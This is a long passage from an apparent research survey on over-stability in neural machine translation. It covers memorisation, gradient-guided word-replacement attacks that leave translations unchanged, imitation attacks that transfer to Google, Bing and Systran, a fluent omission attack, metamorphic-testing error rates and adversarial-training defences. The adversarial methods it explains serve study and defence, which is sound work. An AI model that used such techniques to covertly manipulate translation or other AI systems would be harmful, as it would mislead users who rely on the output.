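Rare words raised the counterfactual memorisation score, and repetition of the target sentence slightly lowered it. The apparent conflict with Raunak and Menezes's findings comes from different definitions of memorisation. A common sentence is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen that pair, so it involves little counterfactual memorisation, but a model may still produce it in full from only part of its source. The models mostly did not memorise the noisiest pairs, because they had failed to learn them even after 100 passes through the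 data.

Memorisation can also pass from one model to another. Companies often train a small "student" model on translations produced by a larger "teacher", because the student needs less computing power to run. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared such students with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. They took the training translations that each model reproduced exactly and measured the share that it could also produce from 75% of the source. On average across five language directions, this share was 57% higher in the students. From English into German, it was 0.63% for the student, 0.36% for the ordinary small model and 0.88% for the teacher. The students had seen only about 18% of the original translations, the ones that the teacher had reproduced.

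Dankers and Raunak also counted cases in which a model gave the same translation at least five times across the training sources. They excluded translations with high estimated quality, because sources such as "Thank you for your visit at our website" and "Thanks for visiting our website" rightly share one German sentence. Between 0.5% and 1.7% of sources remained, depending on the model and languages. These cases resemble over-stability, but were found without searching for source edits that leave the output unchanged. Some of the remaining sources may be paraphrases of each other. Dankers and Raunak call memorisation and hallucination "niche phenomena" that users rarely meet.

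### Memory in language-model translators

Large language models are trained on far more target-language text than matched translations, so they might seem especially likely to supply sentences from memory. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested how such memorisation affects translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and included sentences from a translation test in the training text of some of them.

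Seeing each source together with its translation raised the models' BLEU scores on those sentences by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Seeing only the target sentences gave small and inconsistent gains, and increasing the number of copies to 100 did not help. To produce a memorised sentence as a translation, a model therefore needed to have learned its link to the source. This supports the view that memory depends on a trigger in the source and counts against a purely target-side explanation. However, the experiment always used intact sources, so it does not show how much of a source the model needs to retrieve a learned translation.

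There is less evidence about memorisation in commercial language models, whose training data is secret. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate passages from two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. One work had two published English translations and the other had none. Experts gave the translations of the first an average of 95.2 out of 100, and those of the second 79.9. Two passages full of rare pharmacological terms caused most of the gap, and the second work's other passages averaged within 4 points of the first work. The models can evidently translate well without a published version to recall, but the two works differ too much in content to rule out some help from memory.

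### The edited talks as a test

Parts of the 2019 results fit the decoder view well. In four of the nine edited sentences that Chaturvedi and colleagues print, the search replaced the final full stop with a word such as "rank" or "surely", and the translation still ended in a full stop. In another, the search changed "There are many, many problems out there" to "look numerous supported stays behold problems hundred there", and the French Transformer kept the translation "Il y a de nombreux problèmes". The edited source still has "problems" and now has "numerous", but "There are" is gone. "Il y a" is one of the most common ways to begin a French sentence, so the decoder could have supplied it with little input from the source.

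If this were the main cause, source words should be easiest to replace when the target context makes their translations likely. Function words should then be easier to replace than topic words, but the search replaced both. This is only mild evidence against the view, because a topic word can also be highly predictable, as "Herren" is. The search could also swap one topic word for another that supported the same translation, as when it replaced "people" with "humans" and the German kept "Menschen". A better test would compare the Margin of each target word with how easily the search can replace the matching source word.

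The beginnings of the translations are harder for this view to explain. When the decoder chooses the first word, it has no earlier target words to follow, only the source and what it has learned about how sentences tend to start. Yet several of the clearest errors are at the beginning, where "Kein" remained although "Not" was no longer in the source, and "J'étais" remained although "I" was gone. Beam search may explain a little of this, because it can keep a first word that leads to a very probable continuation. But the continuation must then get most of its support from the remaining source words.

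On this view, common training sentences should also be the most stable, but the evidence is mixed. In the English–German system of Raunak and Menezes, memorised pairs that occurred twice were more stable than those that occurred once when their endings were edited, but less stable when the retained part was edited. In both Russian systems, the pairs that occurred twice were less stable under either kind of edit.

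Chaturvedi and colleagues drew their 500 sentences from a test set, so the models could have memorised a complete translation only if the same sentence occurred in the training talks. Raunak and Menezes found that even among training pairs, only 0.25% were memorised, while the 2019 search succeeded on more than 60% of unseen sentences. These figures measure different things, because the first test cuts off the end of a sentence and the second tunes its edits to the model, but the gap is far too large for memorised sentences to explain most of the successes.

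Stock phrases are a more plausible cause than whole memorised sentences. Dankers and colleagues found that repeated target sentences were easier to predict even for models that had not trained on the sentence pair, so an unseen sentence made of stock phrases could be stable because it is also easy to predict. But stock phrases should affect any model trained on the same talks, so they do not explain why the edits seldom worked on the other models.

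## The view that the search for such inputs produces the effect

A sceptic can accept the results of the 2019 experiment and still doubt that they reveal much about translation. Chaturvedi and colleagues built their edited sentences with a procedure that selects words for keeping the old translation probable, so it is hardly surprising that many translations stayed the same. Most of the edited sentences are also nonsense, so they have no correct translation. On this view, almost any network has inputs like these, but users never enter them, and the success rate mainly measures how good the search is.

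The sceptic can borrow a standard from research on over-sensitivity. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) treats a drastic change in a model's output as a fault if the edit preserved the source's meaning. The matching test for over-stability would exclude gibberish, as Tramèr and colleagues' standard does.

### Counting the possible inputs

The sentence about the undiscovered body has 14 pieces, and the search replaced six of them. The German experiment offered about 9,700 candidate words for each position, so the number of ways to replace six pieces is

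$$\binom{14}{6} \times 9{,}700^6 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{27}.$$

Nobody has measured what share of these sentences would keep the translation, but an experiment with language models gives a rough idea. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues used a search to find short, mostly unintelligible prompts that made a model continue with a chosen sentence (*Evil twins are not that evil*, 2024). They deleted the tokens that made no difference, then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones. For half of the remaining tokens, 15 or fewer of the replacements left the continuation unchanged.

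Suppose that 15 in 10,000 candidates are harmless at each position of the German example too, and that the positions don't affect one another. The probability that six random replacements would leave the translation unchanged is then $0.0015^6$, or about one in $10^{17}$. Yet about 28 billion of the possible sentences would produce the same translation. Such inputs could therefore be numerous enough for a search to find but too rare for anyone to type by accident.

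This calculation is only an illustration, since replacements surely affect one another, but it helps to explain how such inputs can be both numerous and rare. Jacobsen and colleagues found that they could change the content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing a network's internal values, and wrote of "vast regions" of vulnerable inputs. Those regions could still be a negligible fraction of all possible inputs.

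The successful inputs can also be fragile. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) removed a single token from gibberish prompts that had made language models produce a chosen text, and fewer than 20% of the prompts still worked.

The 2019 search succeeds mainly because gradients guide it, not because it makes many attempts. For a sentence of 14 pieces, it proposes at most 70 replacement words over its five sweeps, and the model translates only the final result. A guided search can find very rare inputs, so its success rate is weak evidence of how common they are.

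### Where a search fails

If a search could make any network produce any output, its successes would mean little. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, tested this with a chatbot trained on technical-support conversations. They collected 500 ordinary replies that the model had given to test messages and wrote 1,000 hostile ones. They then searched for inputs that would make the model produce each reply under greedy decoding.

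When the input embeddings could take any values, not just those of real words, the search found inputs that produced 95% of the ordinary replies but only 7.2% of the hostile ones, which the model does not normally produce. An attack on a translation is easier because its target is a sentence that the model already produces.

He and Glass also tried a version that pushed the inputs towards real words. It reached 63.4% of the ordinary replies, but none once each position was rounded to an actual word. The search had missed inputs that certainly existed, since every ordinary reply had come from a real message. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a sentence is safe, nor does a successful one show that the fault is common.

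There is better evidence for the claim that almost any network has such inputs. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) attacked models for four other tasks: recognising paraphrases, ranking documents, suggesting replies and picking summary sentences. For a given text, they searched for an unrelated one that the model would treat as equivalent or relevant, excluding words close in meaning to the original. On two paraphrase datasets, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time. A version that used a language model to make the text more fluent succeeded on 98.6% of one dataset and 88.8% of the other. They used an automatic similarity score, not human judges, to confirm that the texts were unrelated.

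### Trying the inputs on commercial systems

If the edited sentences work only because of quirks in one network, they should fail on another. The cross-model BLEU scores from 2019 suggest that they mostly fail. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tested this more directly on systems in public use.

The researchers had no access to the internal values of Google's, Bing's or Systran's translators, so they built copies. They sent each system about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations, and trained a large Transformer on the results. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of its original on a standard test. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

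The researchers then attacked the copies by replacing words in each sentence until the next replacement would have changed the copy's translation. To choose each replacement, they used a gradient estimate like HotFlip's to shortlist 50 candidates and computed the true loss for each. They then gave the edited sentences to the original systems. The test set was 200 news sentences, and the results date from April 2020.

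| Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Tokens changed in those sentences | 34.3% | 29.2% | 37.4% |
| Successful edits that also worked on the original system | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The success rates on the copies are not comparable with the 2019 rates. This attack keeps the last version that still worked, so it fails only if it can't make any replacement. The 2019 search did not keep the last working version.

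The last row matters more for the sceptic's case. It shows that for 20 to 31 of the 200 sentences per system, a commercial translator gave the same output after a heavy edit that nobody had tuned directly on that translator.

The copies were trained to resemble their originals, which raises the share of edits that transfer. Edits found on a large Transformer trained on ordinary human translations worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as edits found on its copy. In a smaller experiment with TED talks, where Wallace and colleagues trained both the victim and the copy, 38% of the edits transferred. They then slightly altered the victim's translations to make the victim harder to copy. As the similarity of the two models' outputs fell from 69.7 to 53.5 BLEU, transfer fell from 38% to 27%. Two models trained on separate halves of the talks still shared 11.5% of the edits.

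These rates are compatible with the low scores of 2019, because the two studies measured different things. In the attack on the German Transformer, the German BLSTM's two translations had a BLEU score of 20.63. If one sentence in ten had kept exactly the same translation and the rest had scored about 12, the average would have been close to that. (BLEU for a whole test set is not a simple average, but the approximation is good enough here.) Chaturvedi and colleagues call their edited sentences "not transferable in nature", but an average is not enough to support that, and they did not report how many translations matched exactly.

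Transfer is more common in language models, at least by a looser standard. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that had the same effect on the model Vicuna as ordinary ones, and gave 100 of them to other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts got the top rating; on Claude 3 Haiku, 36% did. This standard is looser because a good answer can take many forms, while an unchanged translation has to match word for word. Many of the garbled prompts also kept the main words of the original.

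Shared training seems to make a large difference to whether an attack on one model works on another. Song and colleagues tuned paraphrase attacks on one BERT model and tried them on a second that started from the same general-purpose network, where 64.5% of the most effective kind still worked. None worked on RoBERTa, which had a different starting point.

The evidence on transfer counts against the extreme version of the sceptical view. If an edit left one model's translation unchanged purely through an accident of that model, it should almost never do the same for another, but about one edit in nine transferred between models with no training sentences in common. Some of these edits may show legitimate invariance, which should transfer more readily than faults because any good translator would keep the same output. Wallace and colleagues say their attack rarely produced paraphrases, but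 they give no count.

### One fluent word

The sceptic also claims that such inputs look nothing like normal text. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* with a different kind of edit. They added a second sentence after a news sentence and searched for a single word to join the two that would make the translator leave out everything after the first sentence. The complete text had to read naturally.

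In each round, the search uses the model's gradients to move the joining word's embedding in the direction that makes the first sentence's original translation more probable. It then finds the 20 nearest entries in the vocabulary and keeps the one that the language model GPT-2 rates as most natural in context. The attack succeeds if the new translation differs from the translation of the first sentence alone by at most five tokens. Otherwise the search continues for up to 100 rounds.

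The attack succeeded in 76% of cases on a Marian model translating English into French and in 50% on one translating English into German, averaged over five different added sentences. On mBART, a multilingual model, the rate into French was 71%. Longer additions were usually harder to hide, and the longest went untranslated in only 14% of the German cases. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also give one example that worked on the commercial translator DeepL.

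The counting argument cannot explain these results. With one free position, the number of possible inputs equals the size of the vocabulary, and the search finds such inputs after translating at most 100 of them.

The study has two weaknesses. The five-token allowance is generous when the added sentence is very short. One of the five added sentences has only three words, so a translation could include it in full and still count as a success. The original and new translations were nearly identical, though, with BLEU scores of 95 or more out of 100, which suggests that most successes were real omissions. The more serious weakness is that Sadrizadeh and colleagues report no results for a random joining word or no joining word. Some models may often drop a second sentence whatever the joining word, especially if they were trained mainly on single sentences.

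Wallace and colleagues had earlier used a copy of Bing's translation system to find one meaningless phrase that works without a new search for every sentence. Adding it tended to make the system drop both the phrase and any text after it. On Bing itself, this happened for 76 of 100 test inputs. The phrase is obvious gibberish, but the sentences before and after it can be normal.

Omission is a form of over-stability, since a text with two sentences gets the same translation as a text with only the first. The output leaves out part of the source, but everything in it still translates something in the source. When words are replaced, as in the 2019 result, the output can include things that the source no longer mentions, such as the "I" in "J'étais".

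The causes may differ too. The decoder can omit a sentence just by choosing the end-of-sentence marker too early. Voita and colleagues found that the source's share in a prediction drops sharply at that marker, so this may be a weak point. Keeping a translation after heavy replacement requires the model to choose every word as before, even though much of the source text that supported those choices is gone. The repair view explains little about omission either, because the first sentence was never damaged. The omission attacks show that over-stability can occur with fluent text, but they are not evidence that fluent replacements would have the same effect as the garbled ones.

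Language models can also produce the same output after heavy edits to ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia, averaging 39 tokens, and deleted one token at a time for as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. On average they could remove 61% of the tokens. Choosing the deletions still involved a search, but a small one, with fewer than 800 attempts per passage. They conclude that the odd behaviour of prompts found by search comes from how these models process language in general.

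This supports the idea that heavy edits can leave the output unchanged even without an enormous search, but a continuation depends mostly on the last few words of a text and can be good without reflecting everything before them, whereas a good translation has to reflect the whole source. The main test also covered only 208 passages, which may have been unusually stable because they all had continuations that a prompt found by search could reproduce.

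The sceptic can point to a study of translation models under other attacks. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) changed English sentences in several ways to disrupt their Russian translations. Except when they scrambled letters, the translations generally changed about as much as the sources did, as one would hope. But attacks designed to change the output are unlikely to find cases where it stays the same, and averages would hide those cases anyway.

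### When the input is nonsense

Even if the edited sentences were as rare as the sceptic supposes, a user could still want a warning when the input makes no sense. Someone who reads only the fluent translation of a badly scanned line, for example, cannot tell that anything was wrong with the source.

Chaturvedi and colleagues support their position by comparing it with He and Glass's principle that a helpful chatbot should never insult its user, whatever the input. The comparison is loose because an insult is unacceptable in itself, whereas "Das Ganze ist mehr als die Summe seiner Teile" is a good sentence that can be faulted only as a translation of that particular source. The argument about the user's trust is stronger because it doesn't depend on the output being offensive.

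The rarity of such inputs also does not protect a system from someone who is looking for them. K P's example of a filter that checks only translations involves a deliberate attacker, and the attacks on Google, Bing and Systran did not need access to the systems' internal values.

The model's own confidence is a poor warning sign, because the 2019 search keeps the old translation probable. *Ignorance is Bliss* instead proposes training the system to answer noisy input with a fixed dummy sentence. A separate language model could also be used to reject text to which it assigns too low a probability. In tests by Song and colleagues, a threshold that caught 90% of the most garbled attacks wrongly rejected at most 5.2% of real texts. Catching 90% of the more fluent attacks meant rejecting 14% to 95% of real texts, depending on the task. Such a filter would have particular trouble with the omission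 attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues, because their search uses a language model to choose the joining word.

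## Whether it happens with ordinary, meaningful sentences

Gupta and colleagues tested how often commercial translation systems give the same output after an ordinary edit that was not designed to cause this. They changed one word or phrase of a news sentence at a time, tried to keep the sentence readable, and looked for translations that stayed exactly the same. Tests that use garbled inputs or phrases tuned to one model do not show how often this happens with ordinary edits.

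They illustrate the idea with a story from the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The Norwegian team's cooks wanted 1,500 eggs, used Google Translate to write the order in Korean, and received 15,000. Nobody in the kitchen could have spotted the mistake by reading the Korean. But translating a second order, for 15,000 eggs, could have exposed it, because both orders would have had the same translation, which couldn't be right for both.

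Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks whether two outputs are related as expected, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct translation of either sentence.

### The four steps

The test starts by making many edited versions of each sentence, using one of two methods. The replacement method hides one word at a time and uses BERT, the Transformer from the reading-comprehension experiments, to predict words that fit the gap. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and possessive pronouns, and skips very common words. The deletion method removes one complete phrase, which it finds with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure.

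The program then filters the edits. For replacements, it throws out any edit that uses a synonym listed in either of two online dictionaries, uses a different form of the same word, such as "say" for "said", or changes the grammatical structure of the sentence. For deletions, it keeps only those that remove more than six letters, because removing short words often left the meaning unchanged.

The program then sends the original and all its edited versions to the translation system. It compares the translations as strings of characters and flags every edited sentence whose translation is identical to the original's. This is a black-box test because it uses only the system's output.

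Gupta and colleagues used 200 sentences from CNN, half about politics and half about business, averaging about 19 words each. They tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator from English into Hindi and Chinese. Two of the researchers read every flagged pair and decided whether it was a real error. A replacement counted if the edited sentence was well formed and differed in meaning from the original.

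### Missing words and kept words

One politics sentence describes the situation at the southern border as "now a near system wide meltdown". BERT suggested replacing "meltdown" with "development". Google gave both versions the same Hindi translation, which means that the situation is now "a nearby system". It mistranslated "near", treated "system" as the main noun, and left out "meltdown". The translation was already wrong before the edit, and changing the last word made no difference because nothing in the Hindi translated it.

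A name can disappear in the same way. In a shorter, earlier report by Gupta, the test changed "Draper says" at the end of a quotation to "Kane says". Google's Hindi translation left out the speaker both times.

Other pairs are closer to the 2019 result. One business sentence says that the South "has emerged as a hub" of car manufacturing. When "died" replaces "emerged", the Chinese translation still says that the South has become a hub, which is the opposite of the source. The edited sentence is a little odd because it goes on to give low manufacturing costs as the reason, so a human translator might suspect a mistake, but would have little justification for translating "died" as "become".

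In the first two cases, the edit only reveals an existing omission, but it leaves "become" without support in the source. Gupta and colleagues say their test is especially good at finding missing and mistranslated words, but they do not count how many pairs involve an omission.

### False alarms

The replacement test flagged 799 pairs, of which 452 (57%) were real errors. Many of the others came from edits that the filters had failed to remove. Some edited sentences were ungrammatical, such as one about accepting praise in which "show you received it" became "take you received it". Others contained synonyms missing from the dictionaries. Some replaced words mattered little to the meaning, as when threats "aimed at the heart of democracy" became threats "posed at" it. The deletion test also sometimes removed a word that added almost nothing.

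The remaining false alarms are harder to classify, because the translation system supplied the missing word itself. After the test removed "important" from "crucially important", the Hindi translation still contained "important". Gupta and colleagues treat this as a successful prediction, as they do with the missing "months" in "Three later", but they count the restored "European" as an error. Their list of errors would be shorter if all such guesses counted as good repairs, and longer if a translation had to convey exactly what the source contains.

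The judgements about replacements can also be disputed. Gupta's earlier report treats "They are doing anything completely different" as a meaningful variant of "They are doing something completely different" and counts the unchanged Chinese and German translations as errors, but many English speakers would reject the edited sentence.

An optional filter reduces false alarms by turning each sentence into a vector with another neural network and discarding pairs whose vectors are too similar. With a cutoff of 0.99, the share of real errors among the flagged politics pairs for Google's Chinese translations rose from 58% to 69%, but the number of real errors found fell from 92 to 61. Filtering strictly enough to remove every false alarm left only 28 real errors across all the settings. The filter sometimes discards real errors in which a single word matters, as it did with two versions of the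 sentence about praise, one with "show" and one with "think", whose similarity was 0.993.

### From error counts to a base rate

Gupta and colleagues report 308 wrong translations for Google and 223 for Bing. These totals combine the replacement and deletion tests, and a single pair can add two wrong translations. They show that the errors exist, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of edits the researchers tried.

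After filtering, the politics set contained 11,639 sentences. Subtracting the 100 originals leaves 11,539 edited ones. Google gave 159 of these the same Chinese translation as the original, and 92 of the 159 were real errors:

$$\frac{159}{11{,}539} \approx 1.4\%, \qquad \frac{92}{11{,}539} \approx 0.8\%.$$

For Hindi, 44 translations stayed the same (0.4%) and 28 were real errors (0.2%). The next table adds the business sentences, for a total of 24,043 edits per system and language. All four rows use the same edited English sentences, before the optional filter is applied.

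| System and target language | Same translation | Real errors | Real errors as a share of flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chinese | 303 (1.26%) | 182 (0.76%) | 60% |
| Google, Hindi | 131 (0.54%) | 84 (0.35%) | 64% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 (1.41%) | 183 (0.76%) | 54% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 (0.11%) | 3 (0.01%) | 11% |
| All four | 799 (0.83%) | 452 (0.47%) | 57% |

Overall, about one edit in 200 led to a real error. The rate was nearly the same for deletions. Of 12,316 deletions, 92 (0.75%) left the translation unchanged, including 54 (0.44%) that led to real errors.

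Bing made only three real errors in Hindi, while the same English edits produced 183 in Chinese. Some of this gap may come from distinctions that Chinese does not mark, which the researchers' rule for labelling replacements did not exclude. But Google made 84 real errors in Hindi, so the language alone cannot explain Bing's result. Over-stability on readable sentences evidently varies widely between systems, and at least one commercial system in 2020 almost entirely avoided it in Hindi.

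The German results are less complete. Gupta's earlier report lists 289 unchanged translations for Google but gives no count of edited sentences. Only 118 of the 289 (41%) were real errors, probably because the report used fewer synonym checks.

### Why 1% and 60% are not rival estimates

These rates don't show that the effect is about fifty times rarer in normal text, because they can't be compared directly with the success rates of more than 60% from 2019. The 2020 rates are percentages of edits, whereas the 2019 rates are percentages of original sentences for which a search produced an edited version that worked.

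The 2020 data can be used to show how much this matters. Each politics sentence had about 115 edited versions. If every edit had an independent 1.38% chance of leaving Google's Chinese translation unchanged, the chance that at least one of the 115 would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0138)^{115} \approx 0.80.$$

A tester who tried all the edits and counted a single unchanged translation as success would then report a success rate of 80%, or about 60% if only real errors counted. The true rates are probably lower, because unchanged translations tend to cluster in certain sentences. For example, when a translation omits a phrase, any edit inside that phrase leaves the output unchanged.

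The 2020 test changed only one word, so the rest of the sentence still supported the old translation, whereas the 2019 search often changed two words in five. That should make an unchanged output more likely in the 2020 test. But the 2019 search looked for words that would preserve the translation, while the 2020 test used words that BERT suggested without regard to the translation system. The 2020 test also used Google and Bing, which were large commercial products, while the 2019 models were small. No simple conversion can correct for all these differences.

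The earlier experiment had no comparison run with words chosen independently of the model, and the 2020 rate partly makes up for that. If a single untuned edit changes a commercial system's output about 99% of the time, several together should almost always change it. Unless the small TED models behaved very differently, most of their 60% must be due to the search. The sceptic is therefore largely right about the size of the 2019 figure, but would be wrong to claim that the fault exists only in inputs tuned to a model.

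### Later runs of the same test

*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) repeated the replacement test from English into Chinese on 1,200 news sentences, including the original 200. Its labelling was more careful, with twenty graduate students, all native speakers of Chinese, judging the pairs without knowing which of several testing methods had produced them. Of Google's 876 unchanged translations, 534 (61%) contained real errors, as did 206 of Bing's 556 (37%).

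On the original 200 sentences, the number of unchanged translations was lower than in 2020:

| System | Unchanged, 2020 study | Unchanged, 2024 study | Real errors, 2020 study | Real errors, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 303 | 202 | 182 | 152 |
| Bing | 338 | 181 | 183 | 91 |

The repeat study may have found fewer errors because the systems had improved or because it generated fewer edited sentences. In the second case, the error rate could have been the same in both studies.

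The 2024 results also suggest that many of the cases come from a few texts. Of Google's 876 unchanged translations, 293 came from the 100 sports sentences and only 16 from the 100 travel sentences. The risk for a particular sentence may therefore differ from the average rate of 1%.

In a smaller study, *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023), Xie, Jin and colleagues found no cases. They collected translations from Google, Bing and the Chinese service Youdao on 28 February 2023. They made one replacement per sentence and removed unsuitable edits by hand, which left 274 pairs from English into Chinese and 102 from Chinese into English. In every pair, all three systems changed their translation of the replaced word.

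This is encouraging, but 274 pairs are too few to show that the fault has gone. At the 2020 rate of 0.76% real errors, a system would make about two errors on average and have about a one-in-eight chance of making none. The result rules out a rate of several per cent on sentences like these, but not a rate just below one per cent.

### Tests that miss these errors

Most automatic tests of translation systems look for the opposite fault, a translation that changes too much after a small edit to the source. He and Meister (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assume that similar source sentences should have translations with similar structures. Their test replaces one word in the source and flags the pair if the grammatical structures of the two translations differ too much. TransRepair also replaces a word with a similar one, but compares the wording of the translations.

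Both tests reward similarity, so an unchanged translation passes them perfectly. Google's Chinese translation still described the South as having become a hub after the source changed from "emerged" to "died", and the two translations were identical. Such tests can't distinguish a system that handles an edit well from one that ignores it.

Gupta and colleagues ran the two similarity tests on the same 200 sentences. Their own method found 213 wrong Chinese translations for Google and 218 for Bing. The similarity tests found only 18 of these for each system, or about 8%. The results overlap somewhat because a badly translated original sentence belongs to many pairs. One edit may leave its translation unchanged and another may disrupt it, so both kinds of test can find the same bad translation.

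But the similarity tests needed far fewer sentences. In Google's Chinese translations, He and Meister's test found 67 faulty pairs using 4,025 sentences, and TransRepair found 67 using 405. The replacement test needed more than 24,000 to find 182. The comparison is rough because the methods choose their edits differently, but it suggests that an edit is much more likely to change a translation too much than to leave it unchanged.

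The test for identical outputs misses cases where a system ignores the edited word but switches to a synonym elsewhere, because the two translations then differ. The rates it reports are therefore probably too low, even though the people who label the pairs may accept too many doubtful ones.

### The same systems also change too much

Xie and colleagues made it possible to study both faults in the same pairs of sentences. They changed "during the pandemic" to "during the holiday" in one English sentence. Bing translated the new word correctly but also changed its translation of "policies" from a word for insurance policies to one for government policies, although that part of the English was the same.

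Over-sensitivity was common in this sample of 274 English pairs. Google's translations of words outside the edit differed in meaning in 51 pairs, Bing's in 34 and Youdao's in 53, or between 12% and 19%. Every translation reflected the edit, so the sample contained no cases of over-stability.

Fadaee and Monz found a similar instability when they made about 10,000 small edits. One German sentence about a coach accident mentions 43 senior citizens on board. When the researchers changed the number to 45, the English translation omitted the senior citizens and described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

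Their annotators found changes in quality in 26% of cases for the recurrent network and 19% for the Transformer. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures are not error rates. They are still many times higher than the commercial systems' rate of unchanged translations, which was about 1%.

Like the similarity tests, this study cannot show how often its models were over-stable. Fadaee and Monz expected a good translation to change by at most a couple of tokens, so a translation that ignored the new number completely would have counted as stable. Still, a model left a group of passengers out of its translation when their number went up by two, which makes it hard to describe the model as simply insensitive to the source.

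### Negation and language-model translators

The volatility study and the similarity tests provide little evidence about negation, where one small word reverses a sentence's meaning. Fadaee and Monz deliberately excluded it because adding "not" can legitimately change the rest of a translation. Negation is a hard test for over-stability because nearly all of the source stays the same, and a system that misses the small word will reproduce the old translation.

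Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open language models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, on negation in readable sentences. One of their datasets has short pairs such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". The other adds negation to 216 longer sentences from a standard translation collection, for example by changing a statement that someone testified by video link to say that he did not. The languages were English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

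They report that the models preserved polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, almost perfectly. They do not count identical outputs, but if a model translates the affirmative sentence as affirmative and the negative one as negative, the two translations cannot be the same. Over-stability must therefore have been very rare for these edits, even in fairly small models.

This evidence covers only explicit negation with words such as "not", and the pairs in one dataset are very simple. A model could handle "not" reliably and still overlook an unusual noun or leave out the speaker of a quotation, the kinds of error found in Google's translations in 2020.

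*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes metamorphic testing of language models as "surprisingly understudied". Its research group collected 191 relations that should hold between outputs in 24 language tasks, built 36 of them into a testing program, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. That is far more tests than anyone had run on Google and Bing in 2020, but the paper does not report how often translations stayed unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues do not test changes of name or number. For language-model translators, the near-perfect result on negation is therefore the closest available counterpart to the 2020 base rate.

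## Whether training can remove the effect, and at what cost

When an attack exposes a fault, researchers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they generate inputs that trigger the fault, pair each one with the right answer, and train the model on the pairs. For over-sensitivity, they already have the right answer, because an edit that keeps the meaning leaves the original translation correct. This is why models could learn from sentences with grammatical errors paired with their usual translations.

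An over-stable model should stop producing the old translation, but there may be no correct translation to replace it. For example, nobody can say how to translate "Anything appears gift Those intentionally okay happening" into French. In the doctoral thesis *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems*, Chaturvedi (2022) calls standard adversarial training "infeasible" for this reason.

### Two defences that need no correct translation

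*Ignorance is Bliss* tests two ways around the obstacle on Transformers that translate from English. "Learn to deal" trains the model to translate a clean sentence and its edited version differently. "Learn to ignore" trains it to respond to any noisy input with a fixed sentence, which in German is "Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt" ("This sentence is not correct"). The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

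| Training | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Learn to deal | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Learn to ignore | 27.2% | 37.0% |

The new attack, called "bruteforce" in the supplementary material, differs from the 2019 attack, which succeeded on 61.6% and 64.8% of sentences with undefended Transformers. The printed examples of the new attack have far more edits. In one, the search changed "First, the West is rapidly losing its influence in the world" to "One ; default western are quickly loses his impact towel searching worldwide", replacing everything except the full stop, and the German translation stayed the same.

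As in 2019, many of the new words are closely related to the ones they replaced. The only unrelated words here, "default", "towel" and "searching", replaced "the", "in" and "the". The 84% therefore includes some reasonable guesses, and a model that learns to handle the replacements is partly learning not to make such guesses.

The examples also suggest that the search ran against the defended models themselves. One of these models translated "firewalls" in a clean sentence as "Feuerwehrmänner" ("firemen"), and the search then changed "firewalls" to "firemen" in the source. This makes the test fair, because edits tuned to one model seldom work on another. Edits tuned to the old model would probably have failed on the new one regardless of the defences, which would have made the defences look better than they are.

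### Changing the output without translating the edit

Learn to deal trains the model to avoid one translation but doesn't specify which to produce instead, so a very small change is enough to meet the objective. Suppose a ten-word translation has a probability of 0.95 at every word, or about 0.60 as a whole. If training lowers the probability of one word to 0.30 and raises that of a synonym to 0.65, the probability of the original translation falls to 0.19 and the output changes. The attack then fails, even if the synonym has nothing to do with the edit.

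In the printed examples, some changes to the output are better than others. When "the seventh century A.D." became "hands seventh century Agnes .D.", something was completed in the seventh century "par Agnes .D." ("by Agnes .D.") in the French translation. That is a sensible attempt at the new word, though the model also reworded the verb, which the edit had not touched. When the search replaced "have" with "Hadron" in "We have eco-friendly shrimp", the German translation gained "Hadam-Garnelen" ("Hadam shrimp") but kept "haben" ("have").

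In a third case, the clean sentence mentions a first, second and third floor. The edited source still contains "thirdly floor", but the French translation stops after the second, so the output changed because the model left something out. All three cases count equally as failures of the attack, so even the modest improvement from learn to deal overstates how much more the model's output depends on the source.

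### Refusing nonsense

"Learn to ignore" gives the model a definite target for every noisy input, which probably explains much of its advantage. It is also an easier task than translation, because the edited sentences are full of stray semicolons and misplaced capital letters, which a model can learn to spot without understanding the text.

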